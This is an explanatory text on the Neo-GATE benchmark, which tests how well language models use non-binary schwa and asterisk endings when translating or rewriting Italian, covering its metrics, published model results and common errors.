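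### Neo-GATE and its measures

Translation systems do not normally produce new endings unless asked to. ChatGPT produced none when Vanmassenhove tested it on ambiguous sentences. Piergentili and colleagues therefore built Neo-GATE to test whether models can use these endings on request.

Neo-GATE has 841 English sentences that give no clue to anyone's gender. Each comes with a masculine and a feminine Italian translation, and a third with placeholders where gender would show. To test a particular system, a researcher fills the placeholders with its forms. "The department chair said they might hire new professors" has four such words:

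- masculine: **Il direttore** del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere **nuovi professori**
- schwa: **Lə direttorə** del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere **nuovɜ professorɜ**

The test has 2,479 of these words, about three per sentence. A second linguist independently labelled 15% of the sentences and agreed almost perfectly with the first (a kappa of 0.94).

A program looks for each of these words in a model's translation, in any of its three forms, and calculates:

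coverage = words found in any form ÷ words expected

accuracy = words found with the correct new ending ÷ words found in any form

coverage-weighted accuracy = coverage × accuracy

Suppose a model translates the sentence as "Lə direttorə del dipartimentə ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuovi docenti". The program finds three of the four expected words, "lə", "direttorə" and "nuovi", so coverage is 75%. Two of the three have the new ending, so accuracy is 67%. Coverage-weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 0.67, or 50%, which is the share of expected words that the model got right.

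The model also wrote "dipartimentə", although a department is not a person. A fourth measure, mis-generation, catches this. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026), the formula is:

mis-generation = (words with a new ending − correct ones) ÷ words expected

Here it is (3 − 2) ÷ 4, or 25%. A model that puts new endings everywhere can score over 100%.

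The example also shows that the scores understate a model's performance when it uses a correct but different word. "Docenti" is a good translation of "professors" and fits any gender, but it lowers coverage because it is not the expected word. A correct synonym with a schwa would score worse, because it would also count as a mis-generation.

### Translation results from 2024

Piergentili and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three open models, first with only an instruction and then with one, four or eight worked examples. These are the coverage-weighted accuracies, with the mis-generation rate for each model's best result:

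| Model | Asterisk, no examples | Schwa, no examples | Best with examples | Mis-generation at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 28.2% | 58.8% (schwa) | 46.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.4% | 8.4% | 49.0% (asterisk) | 84.3% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 0% | 0% | 13.4% (schwa) | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | under 0.4% | 5.4% (asterisk) | 18.5% |

All four models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. TowerInstruct without examples had the highest coverage, about 77%, but wrote no new endings. It translated the sentences competently into ordinary masculine and feminine Italian. Its translation training data contained no asterisks or ɜ and only three instances of ə, all in English text.

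GPT-4's performance depended heavily on the form of the prompt. With the asterisk, its score ranged from 3.6% to 55.9% across the prompts with examples. It did best with eight examples, each showing a gendered translation followed by the same sentence with new endings. Even at its best, only about 56% of the new endings it wrote were ones the test expected.

Mixtral's results show why accuracy is misleading on its own. The model reached 90% in one set-up, higher than GPT-4 did in any, partly because it put new endings on so many words that few ordinary masculines or feminines remained. With one type of prompt and a single example of the schwa, it wrote almost two unexpected endings for every word in the test. It turned "spero" (I hope) into "sperə", although Italian verbs in the present tense have no gender, and "rimanere in silenzio" (to remain silent) into "rimanerə in silenziə".

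### Rewriting Italian with the schwa

Mainardi and colleagues had models rewrite Italian sentences, replacing masculine or feminine forms with schwa forms, which is an easier task than translating from English. To create examples, one of the researchers rewrote 2,278 existing Italian translations by hand according to the new guidelines. The team trained some small models on the pairs of original and rewritten sentences, gave larger models a few pairs in the prompt, and tested them all on Neo-GATE's 841 sentences.

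| Model (billions of parameters) | Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Coverage-weighted accuracy | Mis-generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5 (0.22) | Training | 84.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 16.1% |
| BLOOM (0.56) | Training | 85.4% | 55.7% | 47.6% | 17.4% |
| Ministral (8) | 32 examples | 86.6% | 35.6% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 16 examples | 71.6% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| mT0 (0.58) | Training | 91.5% | 23.9% | 21.8% | 7.9% |
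| BLOOMZ (0.56) | Instruction only | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

IT5, the smallest model, got the best result. Its developers had trained it specifically on Italian. An office that wanted to use the schwa consistently might therefore find a small model trained on the office's own rules more practical than a general chatbot. But IT5's score fell from 67.0% to 8.7% when the researchers left out the short label and the end marker that had accompanied every training sentence.

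Mainardi and colleagues note that IT5 scored higher than GPT-4 had in 2024, but the scores are not good evidence that IT5 handles the schwa better, because the tasks were different. IT5 rewrote text that already contained the expected Italian words, while GPT-4 had to produce them in translation. The 2025 guidelines also have no separate plural symbol to learn. GPT-4 might have done much better on the rewriting task.

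High coverage means little in a rewriting test, because a program can achieve it by copying the input. BLOOMZ's coverage was over 91%, though it wrote almost no new endings. A low mis-generation rate can also mislead. MT0's rate was half that of IT5, but MT0 wrote far fewer new endings, and about 73% of those were correct, compared with 81% for IT5.

### Typical mistakes

Mainardi and colleagues read ten random outputs from each model and found two common kinds of error. One is adding a schwa where none belongs. "L'atleta colombianə" (the Colombian athlete) became "L'atletə colombianə", although "atleta" already fits anyone. Models also put the schwa on words for things, as Mixtral did with "silenziə". These mistakes look odd and make a text harder to read, but they do not misgender anyone.

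The other mistake is to use the schwa in only some of the words. "Lə miə amicə tedescə" (my German friend) came out as "Lə miə amicə tedesca", with a feminine adjective. This mistake is easy to overlook, and for a non-binary person it may be the worse of the two, because the feminine ending assigns the gender that the schwas were meant to avoid.

Scores for single words overstate how often a model gets such sentences entirely right. If a model gets 67% of the words right and each sentence has three of them, then, assuming errors are independent, only about 30% of sentences would be entirely correct (0.67³). In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real share may be higher. It would still be well below 67%, and a person would have to check everything.

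Newer models follow instructions more reliably and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Users would still have to specify whether they want the system with "lɜ amicɜ" or the one with "ə amicə", just as they would have to choose between British and American spelling.

Neo-GATE also cannot show whether a model uses the new endings for the right people. None of its sentences indicates anyone's gender, so a program that used a schwa for everyone, even "la signora Rossi", could get a perfect score. GeNTE, which tests neutral wording, avoids this problem by including sentences that should stay gendered. Neo-GATE could similarly add sentences that mention both a non-binary person and a woman, and check that only the words for the non-binary person get the new ending.
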